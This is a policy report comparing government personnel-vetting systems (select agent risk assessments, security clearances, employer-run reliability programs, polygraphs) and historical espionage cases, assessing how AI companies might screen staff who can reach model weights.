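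He is most likely to get caught over the Vienna trip. The agency can compare travel records with its file of approved trips and find the mismatch even if nobody suspects him. The outcome then depends on the reviewer. An alert about a four-day trip to Austria could easily end up among the roughly 92% that reviewers rate as low risk, and he could say that he forgot to file the form. A more curious investigator would pull his credit report, notice the missing debts and ask how he had paid them.

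Even if everything works, this strong warning comes a year after the dinner in Singapore. That may be soon enough to stop a spy who passes on documents month after month, but an insider needs to copy model weights only once, so the warning may come much too late to protect them.

The old reinvestigation cycle would have been slower. His next investigation would have been due in month 60 for a Top Secret clearance, nearly four years after the approach, or in month 120 for a Secret clearance, almost nine years after it.

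Neither system would reveal what he and the consultant said to each other, or that he had copied a file. Computer security has to detect the copying. The agency would also have had almost nothing to find if he had left his debts alone, kept his fees abroad and met the consultant only on approved trips.

Coercion may leave even less evidence. Suppose an intelligence officer visits the parents of the engineer who grew up abroad, and they pass on a threat during one of her regular calls. She receives no money and takes no unusual trips, so neither the FBI nor her agency would get an alert. SEAD 3 would require her to report the threat, but she would have to believe that her security office would help her and her parents rather than simply take away her job.

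## Employer-run reliability checks required by regulators

An SRA and a clearance both leave the decision to government officials who rarely see the person at work. For the most dangerous pathogens and for nuclear power plants, regulators use a third model, in which the government searches its records and the employer must then judge whether the person is reliable and keep watching for changes.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

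In 2008, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins killed himself as the Justice Department was about to indict him, so the case never went to trial. A separate review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt, according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011).

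Ivins needed a Secret clearance to start work at the institute in 1980, according to The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. An Army officer told CBS News that Ivins received a clearance in September 2004 and that the Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The 2004 clearance may have been a later approval. SRAs did not exist at the time of the attacks, but Ivins would have needed one to keep working with anthrax after 2003.

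In 2009, a federal judge ordered a study of Ivins's mental health and its lessons for preventing similar attacks. The nine members of the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, most of them psychiatrists, read his sealed psychiatric records and published their findings in March 2011. They concluded that his decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare.

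Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978. The psychiatrist who treated him then had not seen him for two decades when the anthrax letters arrived, but immediately wondered whether he had sent them. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins did not disclose his illness on medical forms and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behavior. On a 1987 form, he put question marks next to some of the questions. Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* reported the panel's finding that evidence of disqualifying behavior was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who pursued it.

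The panel may have made the problem look easier than it was, because its members already knew the outcome and had records that a court had unsealed. Emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a critical blog post, points out that the panel's chairman had consulted on the FBI's investigation. The panel did not try to profile a typical bioterrorist, and none of its members thought such a profile exists, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

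Even if SRAs had existed in 2001, one would not have stopped Ivins. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that voluntary psychiatric treatment does not disqualify anyone. Ivins probably became a restricted person only in July 2008, when he was committed to a hospital against his will. The Army had already withdrawn his access to the attack strain in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house, and suspended his access to all laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly.

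Ivins's doctors and colleagues knew the most about him, but the officials who approved him did not find out what they knew. Although Ivins was not a foreign spy, this weakness also matters for catching spies.

### Why reviewers rejected military-style vetting for every laboratory

The Defense Department had long run personnel reliability programs for staff who work with nuclear and chemical weapons, and in 2005 it added one for pathogens. A local certifying official reviews each person's medical and personnel records, interviews them and decides whether to trust them. Participants must report anything that might disqualify them or their coworkers.

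After the FBI named Ivins, the government considered whether every laboratory with select agents needed something similar. Three expert groups examined the question in 2009, and none recommended a single national program. They were the National Research Council, which advises the government on science; the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB); and an interagency working group, which the White House set up in January 2009 and whose report came out in January 2010.

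NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) argues there was little evidence that the extra checks could identify a dangerous insider. For example, the board wanted staff who were not vulnerable to coercion but found no objective way to measure that vulnerability. Debts, an affair or many foreign contacts might give somebody a hold over a scientist, but they don't show that the scientist would give in. The board called credit checks essentially meaningless for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. It thought psychological tests could detect major disorders but that finding malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible.

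The National Research Council also made a statistical argument, using figures from its earlier polygraph study. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and gives them all a fairly accurate test. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of the spies, it will also flag 1,598 loyal employees. If it sets the test to flag only about 40 loyal employees, 8 of the 10 spies will pass. Any test for something very rare has this problem, even when the examiner is skilled.

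NSABB also feared that reliability checks would lead the best young scientists to choose another field or push the research abroad. The interagency group's *Report of the Working Group on Strengthening the Biosecurity* (Department of Health and Human Services, 2009) notes that some state and local laws forbid credit checks or drug tests. A public health laboratory might also need extra staff during an outbreak, when there is no time for lengthy vetting.

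NSABB's remaining argument does not apply to AI. The board pointed out that most select agents occur in nature, so a terrorist who cannot get anthrax from a laboratory may be able to get it from soil or a sick animal. Strict vetting of laboratory staff can therefore remove only part of the risk. A company's unreleased model weights have no natural source, so keeping out a dishonest employee would remove more of the risk.

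NSABB may not have had enough evidence to be so confident. The anthrax case was the main reason for its review, but investigators had not briefed it on the personnel side of the case. It also took the SRA's very low failure rate as a sign that laboratories already screened their staff well. The National Research Council was more careful, noting that the SRA might instead be too lenient.

All three groups wanted the government to shorten the list of select agents or rank the agents by risk, so that the strictest rules would cover fewer people. The National Research Council would have kept the SRA but let people appeal based on the circumstances of an old offense, which would help the car thief in the earlier example. The working group wanted laboratories to monitor their staff continuously, with employees reporting on themselves and each other.

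### The Tier 1 suitability assessment

The government adopted much of this in 2012. It placed 13 pathogens and toxins in a top category, Tier 1, and required laboratories that hold them to vet and monitor the staff with access, according to Berger, Roderick and colleagues (2014) in *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research*. This suitability assessment is in addition to the SRA, and each laboratory designs its own.

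The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes three kinds of insider threat to laboratories: someone who joins by posing as a legitimate researcher in order to steal, someone who gives in to coercion or manipulation, and someone who misuses a select agent after a major life change. The first two closely match the infiltrator and the threatened employee that an AI company would fear.

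Before granting access, a laboratory can look at where the applicant has lived, worked and studied, check degrees and licenses, and review minor offenses that the SRA ignores. The guidance suggests that the laboratory ask references about the applicant's honesty and judgement, any conflicting allegiances, and anything that might leave the applicant open to coercion. It can also interview the applicant. For supervisors, it may want to check how many of their staff have complained or left.

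As in a clearance decision, the laboratory considers the whole person, so it can excuse an old offense or refuse someone whose record shows a worrying pattern. Most specific checks are optional. The Federal Select Agent Program does not require drug tests or credit reports, but a laboratory may add them if local law allows.

The engineer in the earlier examples, who copied files at her last job, would pass the SRA. Under a suitability assessment, her new employer could call her former manager, ask the engineer for an explanation and decide whether to believe it. It could also ask about her parents abroad and her share of the work at her friend's company. The employer would still depend on the FBI to learn whether any agency suspected her.

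After granting access, the laboratory must keep assessing each person. The rules require three things:

- a way for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues
- continued monitoring of everyone with access
- training in how to report and what happens next

The Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance reviews, periodic checks of criminal records and visa status, and regular reviews of whether each person still needs access. The access reviews would be useful for model weights, because an engineer who has moved to another project cannot steal files they can no longer open.

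The responsible official must cut off a person's access immediately on finding that they have become a restricted person. The official can also remove someone for other reasons, such as repeatedly ignoring the laboratory's procedures. The guidance encourages laboratories to let staff step back from Tier 1 work voluntarily, to protect people who report concerns, and to set up a way to appeal. A scientist going through a divorce or depression may be much more willing to speak up if they can take a few months off from dangerous work and then return.

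In 2009, the University of Texas Medical Branch was developing a program that also protected privacy. The personnel, employee health and laboratory safety offices each judged a person separately and passed only their conclusions to a certifying official, who could refuse access without reading anyone's medical file. An AI company could copy this arrangement cheaply, and fewer people would be able to leak an engineer's private information.

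### Why a clearance does not replace the employer's check

The Federal Select Agent Program lets laboratories use a clearance investigation as part of the suitability assessment. It warns that the investigation may show whether someone is honest and trustworthy but may not cover everything else the laboratory requires. For example, an investigator may find no sign of disloyalty in a scientist who regularly ignores safety rules.

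An employer may also know that someone has a clearance without knowing what doubts the investigation raised. The Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009) describes this problem in the military's pathogen program. Clearance adjudicators could forgive an old felony or past drug use, but they did not normally tell the local command. Some certifying officials then relied on the clearance without seeing the investigation.

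The nuclear weapons program avoided this by requiring certifying officials to read the results of the investigation themselves. These officials could disagree with the adjudicator, so a person might be allowed to read the most sensitive classified information but not to fill a critical nuclear job. It is reasonable for the two decisions to differ because they concern different risks.

### Access to nuclear power plants

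Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, and they have vetted their own staff under federal rules for decades. The main rule, section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.56), covers anyone who wants to enter a plant's protected areas without an escort, including contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the requirements, but the plant's operator decides who gets this access.

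As the rule stood in 2024, the operator had to confirm the applicant's identity and look into their work history, credit history, character and reputation. It also had to send the applicant's fingerprints through the commission to the FBI for a criminal history check. A reviewing official at the company then weighed all the findings together.

Unlike the SRA, this process lets the employer decide how to weigh a criminal record, so the car thief could still be approved. But the fingerprint check does not show whether the FBI suspects an applicant of spying, which the SRA's search of classified files might reveal.

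The nuclear rule also requires a psychological assessment, which the Tier 1 rules leave to the laboratory. Applicants take a standardized personality test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose results raise concerns. The National Research Council lists nuclear plant staff among the groups that take the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. This long questionnaire can reveal serious mental disorders, but it is much less likely to identify a mentally healthy person who works for a foreign government.

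Everyone with access to the plant is under behavioral observation. Staff learn to notice signs that a colleague may endanger the plant, and they must report those signs as well as their own arrests. A companion rule on fitness for duty adds random drug and alcohol tests and limits on fatigue, mainly for safety.

The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years for most people and every three years for those in certain sensitive jobs. These jobs include administering the plant's important computer networks, which resembles running the servers where an AI company keeps its weights. Plant operators also tell each other whom they have refused or removed, so a person who fails at one plant cannot simply apply to the next.

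The nuclear rule is the closest existing model for vetting private staff who guard something dangerous but mostly unclassified. Under it, employers review each employee's finances and behavior, which the SRA does not cover, and no federal agency has to sponsor the employee. Its main gap is foreign influence, which matters less for a power plant than for model weights that a foreign government wants to copy.

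### Evidence that reliability checks work

There is little direct evidence that these programs stop dangerous insiders. If a program deters a thief or turns one away, nobody may ever find out. Berger and colleagues describe the 2013 meeting of scientists, universities and the FBI, where participants agreed that success was extremely hard to measure. They suggested counting reports of problems, among other things, but a rise in reports could mean either that staff had become more alert or that problems had become more common.

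The Defense Science Board reports that 310 of the 16,498 participants in the military's nuclear reliability program, or about 1.9%, failed in one year. This shows that the program does remove people, but not that any of the 310 would have stolen or sabotaged anything.

The board also used these figures to question whether deeper investigations help. People in critical jobs, who went through the most thorough investigation, accounted for 140 of the failures, compared with 170 among everyone else. The board mistakenly divided both numbers by the size of the whole program instead of the size of each group, and concluded that the rates were about the same. If a quarter of the participants had critical jobs, for example, the failure rates would be 3.4% for them and 1.4% for the others. Without the real group sizes, the figures don't show whether the deeper investigation found more problems.

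The best argument for employer-run checks comes from research on how insiders behave before they do harm. The National Research Council reviewed studies of espionage, fraud and violence and found that truly spontaneous acts are rare. Most offenders move gradually from idea to action and give signs along the way. Colleagues are in the best position to notice these signs, but are likely to miss them without training.

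This gives some reason for optimism about cases like that of the systems administrator who secretly flew to Vienna. A coworker might notice things that no database contains, for example that he stopped complaining about his debts after years of doing so, or that his story about a hiking trip was inconsistent. But the same signs have many innocent explanations, and researchers who look back at known offenders can easily overestimate how clear the signs were at the time. An employee acting under threat, or a well-trained agent, may also show few signs.

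### Silence, favoritism and uneven standards

Monitoring by colleagues works only if they speak up, and they have good reasons not to. NSABB warned that students and junior researchers may hesitate to report a senior scientist who may control their careers. The National Research Council added that people consider whether they trust their supervisor, whether the complaint system seems safe, and what happened to the last person who used it. Managers may ignore a warning because they fear a lawsuit.

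The Army's reliability program was running by 2005, but Ivins kept his access to anthrax until the FBI raided his house more than two years later. The rules for people with his access suggest that he was enrolled. If so, neither his own reports nor his colleagues' led the Army to remove him in that time.

Making the consequences of a report less severe can encourage people to come forward. The American airline pilots' union has a committee of trained volunteers who talk to pilots whose colleagues think they should not be flying. Pilots may trust the committee because it is independent of management and keeps no written records. It would be a poor way to handle suspected espionage, though, because investigators need records and an informal talk might warn the spy. An AI company would probably need one confidential channel for personal troubles and another for suspicious behavior.

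Concerns about an employee can also go unshared after the employee leaves. In 2009, the rules did not require laboratories to give the government the details when they ended someone's access. The interagency group feared that laboratories were passing risky staff from one to the next, and the Defense Science Board recommended a shared database of people permanently removed from such programs. Former employers often tell a new employer little because they worry about liability. Berger and colleagues say this is especially true when the applicant is not a US citizen.

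Favoritism is a danger because refusing a good candidate can hurt the employer. A laboratory may have only one expert on a particular toxin, and an AI company may badly want the engineer who designed its training system. The guidance for Tier 1 laboratories recommends a certifying official outside the person's chain of command and a separate reviewer to give a second opinion. But the responsible official may also act as the reviewer if the laboratory lacks resources, which removes much of the protection at laboratories that may need it most.

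Standards also differ between employers. In the military's pathogen program, some commands used only a few certifying officials to keep decisions consistent, while others used many so that each official would know the people they were judging. Drug testing of civilians varied as well. The pathogen program's failure rate was below 0.1%, compared with almost 2% in the nuclear program. The pathogen researchers may have been more reliable, but their certifying officials may also have been more lenient.

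Federal inspectors can correct only some of the problems with these checks. When they visit a Tier 1 laboratory, they read the security plan and records, interview staff, and check at a minimum that the laboratory has described its program, enrolled everyone and trained them. A laboratory could meet all these requirements and still make bad decisions about people. Inspectors would spot a missing training certificate much more easily than they would discover that staff were too nervous to report a brilliant colleague.

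## How well each method catches spies

No public study measures what share of spies either system stops. The best evidence, almost all of it about clearances, comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Defense Department group that has collected cases of espionage by Americans since the 1980s. There is very little evidence about SRAs. By the end of 2004, the FBI had restricted only one person as an agent of a foreign power.

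### The Defense Department's espionage database

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who spied, or tried to, in those years. Courts convicted most of them. The study also includes people who defected, died or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear. It divides the cases into three periods, and the table adds the figures for all three together.

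| Clearance when the spying began | People |
|---|---|
| Top Secret, with access to specially restricted intelligence (SCI) | 35 |
| Top Secret | 60 |
| Secret | 39 |
| Confidential | 4 |
| None | 62 |
| Unknown | 9 |

About two thirds of the spies, 138 of the 209, held a clearance. People without a clearance rarely have government secrets to sell, so this share is weaker evidence against clearance vetting than it may seem. Of the 62 spies who had no clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice with access to classified information, 10 used secrets they remembered from an earlier job, and 16 passed on unclassified information.

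The same figures are a poor way to compare the Secret and Top Secret investigations, because Top Secret holders have the most valuable secrets and foreign services have the most reason to approach them. Top Secret holders made up about a third of all clearance holders in 2019, but they account for 26 of the 37 cleared spies who began in 1990 or later. The deeper investigation does not make them safer than other clearance holders, but it may still do a lot of good.

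The share of spies without a clearance rose from 18% among those who began spying before 1980 to 43% among those who began in 1990 or later, partly because prosecutors now bring more cases over leaks, controlled exports and secret work for foreign governments. The recent cases are therefore somewhat closer to what an AI company would face.

Fifty-six of the 209 spies were active for at least five years, long enough for a Top Secret holder to come up for reinvestigation. The proportion who lasted that long fell from 37% in the earliest period to 18% in the latest, which Herbig finds heartening. But some people who began spying in the 2000s may not have been found yet.

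Surveillance and tips account for about three fifths of the cases in which the method of detection is known. Suspicious polygraph results and financial analysis appear only among the miscellaneous methods. These figures are rough because the authorities often conceal how they caught someone, but the figures suggest that spies are caught more often by investigators already watching them, or through tips, than by routine checks.

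### Intentions at the time of hiring

Most known spies seem to have decided to spy only after they were hired, too late for a check at hiring to stop them. In the research programme Project Slammer, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 spies, most of them in prison. According to Fischer's *Espionage*, none had taken a position of trust intending to spy. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) likewise states that people rarely join an organization intending to harm it.

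Thirty prisoners who agreed to talk are a small sample, and a spy may prefer to be remembered as someone who drifted into crime. Some spies clearly did not. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she recruited her friend Ana Montes. In 1985, the two flew to Cuba on false passports for training and then built careers in the US government. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and passed secrets to the Cubans for 17 years.

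Another Cuban agent, Kendall Myers, looked for a job with access to secrets because a Cuban official told him to. He became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for about 30 years. Planted agents may be rare, but these cases suggest that they can do great damage and that a clearance investigation can miss them.

AI companies may face more spies with false identities than the old cases imply. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied to it for jobs and that it expects more to do so. Some of these applicants may be ordinary fraudsters. The SRA's fingerprint searches could help catch both fraudsters and spies.

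### Motives and foreign ties

Money was the main motive for 63% of the spies who began in the 1980s, but for 37% of those who began later. In the later group, the main motive was divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, for 35% and disgruntlement for 15%.

Debts and sudden wealth are less reliable clues than these figures suggest. Of the 50 recent spies whose payments are known, 34 received nothing. Some spied out of conviction, and many were caught before anyone could pay them.

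Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began spying before 1980. Herbig gives two reasons for the decline: the Soviet bloc no longer holds the relatives of people in the West, and it has become much harder to blackmail someone for being gay. This is some comfort to the engineer in the earlier examples, whose parents live abroad. But the database includes only spies, not employees who reported a threat or quietly resisted it, so the figures don't show how often foreign governments attempt coercion.

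Foreign ties are common among known spies. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 31 had foreign relatives and 39 had foreign friends, colleagues or business contacts. Nearly half of those 39 were born in the United States, so a check limited to immigrants would have missed them.

Fischer's *Treason 101* examines an earlier set of 148 cases. In 39% of them the spy had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared staff in general. Among spies recruited by a foreign intelligence service, the share was 70%. These figures appear to support the clearance system's interest in relatives, although in most of the cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries.

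Jaros and colleagues tested the clearance guidelines more directly. They compared the pre-arrest behavior of 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material with the 75 disqualifying conditions in an earlier version of the guidelines. The behavior most often matched conditions on foreign influence, foreign preference, personal conduct and the handling of protected information, and least often matched those on money, alcohol, drugs, sexual behavior and outside activities.

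These results are less useful for prediction than they look. Anyone who smuggles out secret documents has broken the rules on protected information, so some of the matches describe the crime itself and give no advance warning. The researchers also relied on public sources, which often leave out a person's debts. Still, the results reflect poorly on the SRA, which covers drugs but not relatives, foreign business or conduct at work.

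Colleagues and friends were often better placed to notice warning signs. In 32 of the 83 cases, somebody noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and nearly a quarter of the offenders told an outsider what they were doing. This supports the employer-run checks described in the previous section, provided that people report what they notice.

### The spies nobody counts

All these figures describe spies who got caught. The database cannot include spies nobody has suspected, applicants investigators rejected before they did any harm, or people who never applied because they expected to fail. Even if clearances stopped 90% of would-be spies, the database would contain only spies from the other 10%.

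The spies missing from the database probably differ from those in it. In the cases Fischer describes, the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers in the act but only 7% of recruited spies. A volunteer may walk into an embassy that the FBI is watching, whereas a recruited spy has professionals to help them avoid mistakes. The database therefore probably contains too many volunteers and too few recruited spies, whom an AI company has most reason to fear.

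It also leaves out foreign nationals. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) counts 1,485 identified spies between 1990 and 2019, including people who targeted private organizations. In the Defense Department's database, 67 people began spying in roughly the same period. Much of the gap presumably comes from Nowrasteh's wider definition of a spy.

Refusal rates are no better as a measure of quality. If an AI company had 5,000 staff and five were foreign agents, a perfect check would refuse only those five. Its refusal rate would be 0.1%, lower than the SRA's rate of about 0.6% (one restriction for every 177 assessments). A worthless check that refused nobody would have almost the same rate as the perfect one. A check that refused one person in 20 at random would look strict, but on average it would stop only one agent in 20.

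### Five agents among 5,000 staff

Suppose the imagined company gives everyone a deep check, similar to a Top Secret investigation, and that the check catches 60% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Nobody knows the real figures, and 60% is probably too high.

The check would flag 3 of the 5 agents and about 250 (5%) of the 4,995 loyal employees, for a total of about 253 people.

For comparison, suppose the company uses a list check similar to the SRA. Assume that the FBI already suspects one agent in ten, that the other agents have clean records, and that 0.5% of loyal employees fall under one of the legal bars. The 0.5% figure is close to the SRA's actual restriction rate, but the one-in-ten figure is a guess.

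| | Deep check | List check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged, on average | 3 | 0.5 |
| Loyal employees flagged | About 250 | About 25 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an agent | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Agents who pass, on average | 2 | 4.5 |

The list check misses nearly all the agents, but a person it flags is slightly more likely to be an agent than a person flagged by the other method. This advantage depends on the guess about how many agents the FBI suspects. If the FBI suspects only one in 20, the chance that a flagged person is an agent falls to 1.0%. But the FBI knows whether it flagged someone over an old felony or over suspected espionage, and a flag for suspected espionage deserves much more attention than the average chance suggests.

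The company would do better to investigate the 253 people whom the deep check flagged than to dismiss them all, which would lose it 5% of its loyal staff. If a second, more careful inquiry recognized 80% of the agents in this group and cleared 95% of the loyal employees, the list would shrink to about 15 people, of whom 2 or 3 would be agents. The company could investigate 15 people thoroughly, or move them to other work in the meantime. But the second inquiry has to use new information, because going over the same debts and relatives would tend to repeat the first check's mistakes.

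The calculation also shows how weak a single indicator can be. Suppose half of the company's staff have relatives abroad, and 70% of the agents do, the same share as among the recruited spies in Fischer. Flagging everyone with foreign relatives would produce about 2,500 names. Roughly 1 in 715 of them would be an agent, compared with 1 in 1,000 across the company, so the company would have learned very little. Asking about foreign relatives is more informative where few employees have them.

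People who pass the deep check are only modestly safer than average. About 4,750 people would pass, including 2 agents, so the chance that any one of them is an agent falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400.

This assumes that the five are already agents when the company checks them. If a foreign service recruits four of them later, a check at hiring has only one agent to find, and it catches 0.6 agents on average instead of 3. Continuous vetting gives the company more chances to catch the others, but it also produces false alarms every year.

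### The polygraph

The polygraph figures in the previous section, for 10 spies among 10,000 employees, come from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). They assume that if one spy and one loyal employee were picked at random, the spy's results would look more suspicious 90% of the time. Examiners can set a strict threshold, which catches most spies, or a lenient one, which spares most loyal employees.

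| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, about 1 in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the lenient one, it is about 1 in 20, but most of the spies keep their jobs. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the agency would need a better test or a group with more spies in it.

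Screening is also harder than questioning a suspect about a particular crime. Without a specific event to ask about, the examiner has to use general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorized. An honest employee may remember a careless remark and worry that "no" is a lie. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their staff.

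A polygraph can still be useful as one clue among several. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. In October 1995 he failed a routine polygraph, which led investigators to look into his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him 13 months later. But a foreign service can prepare its agents for the test. Montes and Velazquez took practice polygraphs during their training in Cuba.

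### Two spies with Top Secret clearances

Two of the cases in Herbig help show what an investigator could have known about a particular person, which averages don't show, although neither case is very recent.

James Fondren retired from the Air Force and started a consulting business in the 1990s. Its only client was Tai-shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was secretly gathering information for a Chinese official. Fondren wrote papers for Kuo for $800 to $1,500 each. He visited China as Kuo's guest, met the official, and later exchanged dozens of emails with him. In 2001, Fondren took a job in the Washington office of US Pacific Command and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing for Kuo, and some of the papers contained classified information.

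Much of the evidence therefore existed before Fondren got his access back. The SRA has no category for any of it, so he would have passed unless a federal agency already suspected him. A Top Secret investigation could have uncovered the trip, the Chinese contact and the odd business with a single client, but he got his clearance anyway. It is unclear what he told the investigators. The client, Kuo, may have looked harmless because he was an American citizen. The FBI began investigating Fondren only after it arrested Kuo at Fondren's house in 2008. A jury convicted Fondren the following year, and he received three years in prison.

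Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, already had a clearance with access to Top Secret information and SCI when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference in June 2011. He was 59. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information in answer to questions about her research. He pleaded guilty and in 2014 was sentenced to 87 months in prison.

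No check before June 2011 could have found the relationship, and a later SRA would not have asked about it. The clearance rules did require Bishop to report foreign contacts, but he reported the woman under a man's name. The rule still gave investigators a real chance to discover the affair, since they could have looked up the supposed man or asked Bishop's colleagues about him. Automated checks of credit and criminal records would probably not have revealed it.

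### Linwei Ding

The public record shows nothing from the time Google hired Ding in 2019 that pointed to a future theft, apart from his Chinese nationality, if one counts that. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material and uploaded it to his personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. When prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, they said he had secretly been working with two companies in China (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

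A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each count of economic espionage carried up to 15 years. Such a light sentence may do little to deter other engineers who are offered large sums for similar files.

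Ding would presumably have passed an SRA, because China is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism and there is no public sign that any agency suspected him in 2019. He could not have held a clearance, because he was not a U.S. citizen. The same rule would have excluded every other Chinese national at Google, and applying it to Ding would not have required any evidence against him.

A deep investigation that accepted foreigners would have examined more, including his contacts and business interests in China. But he was hired in 2019 and began copying the files about three years later, so an investigation at hiring might well have found nothing. A rule requiring staff to declare outside work would have forced him to reveal the Chinese companies or lie about them. Google's best chance of stopping him was probably to notice the uploads.

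### The OpenAI engineer

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, is awaiting trial. He pleaded not guilty to the only charge in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. He could face up to five years in prison. His lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

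Little was on record about him before he got access. *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (Combs, 2026) reports that he is a Saudi national who had worked at Meta before he joined OpenAI in July 2025. None of this suggests spying, and his time at another large technology company would have reassured most employers.

The more worrying claims come from prosecutors, who argued against bail by saying that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which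 executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

Prosecutors also point out that Alfozan's family left after his arrest, using tickets that a member of the Saudi military booked. The defense says this man is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to return.

An SRA would very probably have cleared him, since Saudi Arabia is not on the terrorism list either. He would have been ineligible for a clearance. An interviewer who asked about foreign officials might have learned of the royal, if the contact had already begun and he answered honestly. Even then, job offers from rich foreigners are common in the AI industry and are weak evidence of anything. A duty to report such contacts, like the one clearance holders have, would have given OpenAI a reason to ask him about the royal while he worked there.

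If the allegation about the internal AI tool is true, OpenAI could have noticed the searches without knowing anything about his family, finances or friends, because an engineer on a product team has few obvious reasons to look up which executives will be meeting Saudi ministers.

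## Ways to bring either model into an AI company

An AI company can't simply enroll its staff in either system, because the SRA covers only select agents and a clearance requires classified work. It has four ways to get something similar. It can vet people itself, accept whatever help the government offers, get some staff cleared through classified contracts, or hope that Congress requires an FBI check for people who can reach the weights. The company fully controls only the first, and vetting people itself doesn't give it access to the FBI's files.

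### What AI companies do now

The leading AI companies have been hiring former spies and investigators. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from 9 in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Some of the new staff probably don't watch employees. Anthropic, for example, was advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer, a job that mostly involves studying outside attackers.

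Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff, according to Constantin, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also walls off parts of its offices and separates visitor meeting rooms from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

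The companies have hired people with useful expertise, but they still lack the government's information. A former CIA officer, for example, knows which questions to ask an applicant but can no longer look the applicant up in the CIA's files.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. AI companies publish little about whom they interview or how often they repeat their checks, so it is hard to tell how strict the vetting is. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) also found few details.

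In its filing for investors, Anthropic warns about applicants with false identities and about state-backed actors and competitors who could pressure staff after they join. A company can catch many impostors by checking identity documents in person and calling universities and former employers directly, but these checks don't help if a foreign government threatens an honest employee two years later.

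### Background checks and employment law

A company can lawfully ask applicants about outside jobs, foreign business interests and contacts with foreign officials, and its own staff can call references. The law is stricter when the company pays somebody else to investigate.

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that orders a background report from an outside firm must tell the applicant in writing and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must give the applicant a copy of it and a summary of their rights. Requiring a copy is sensible for most jobs, since background reports often confuse people with similar names, but it also lets a spy find out what the company knows.

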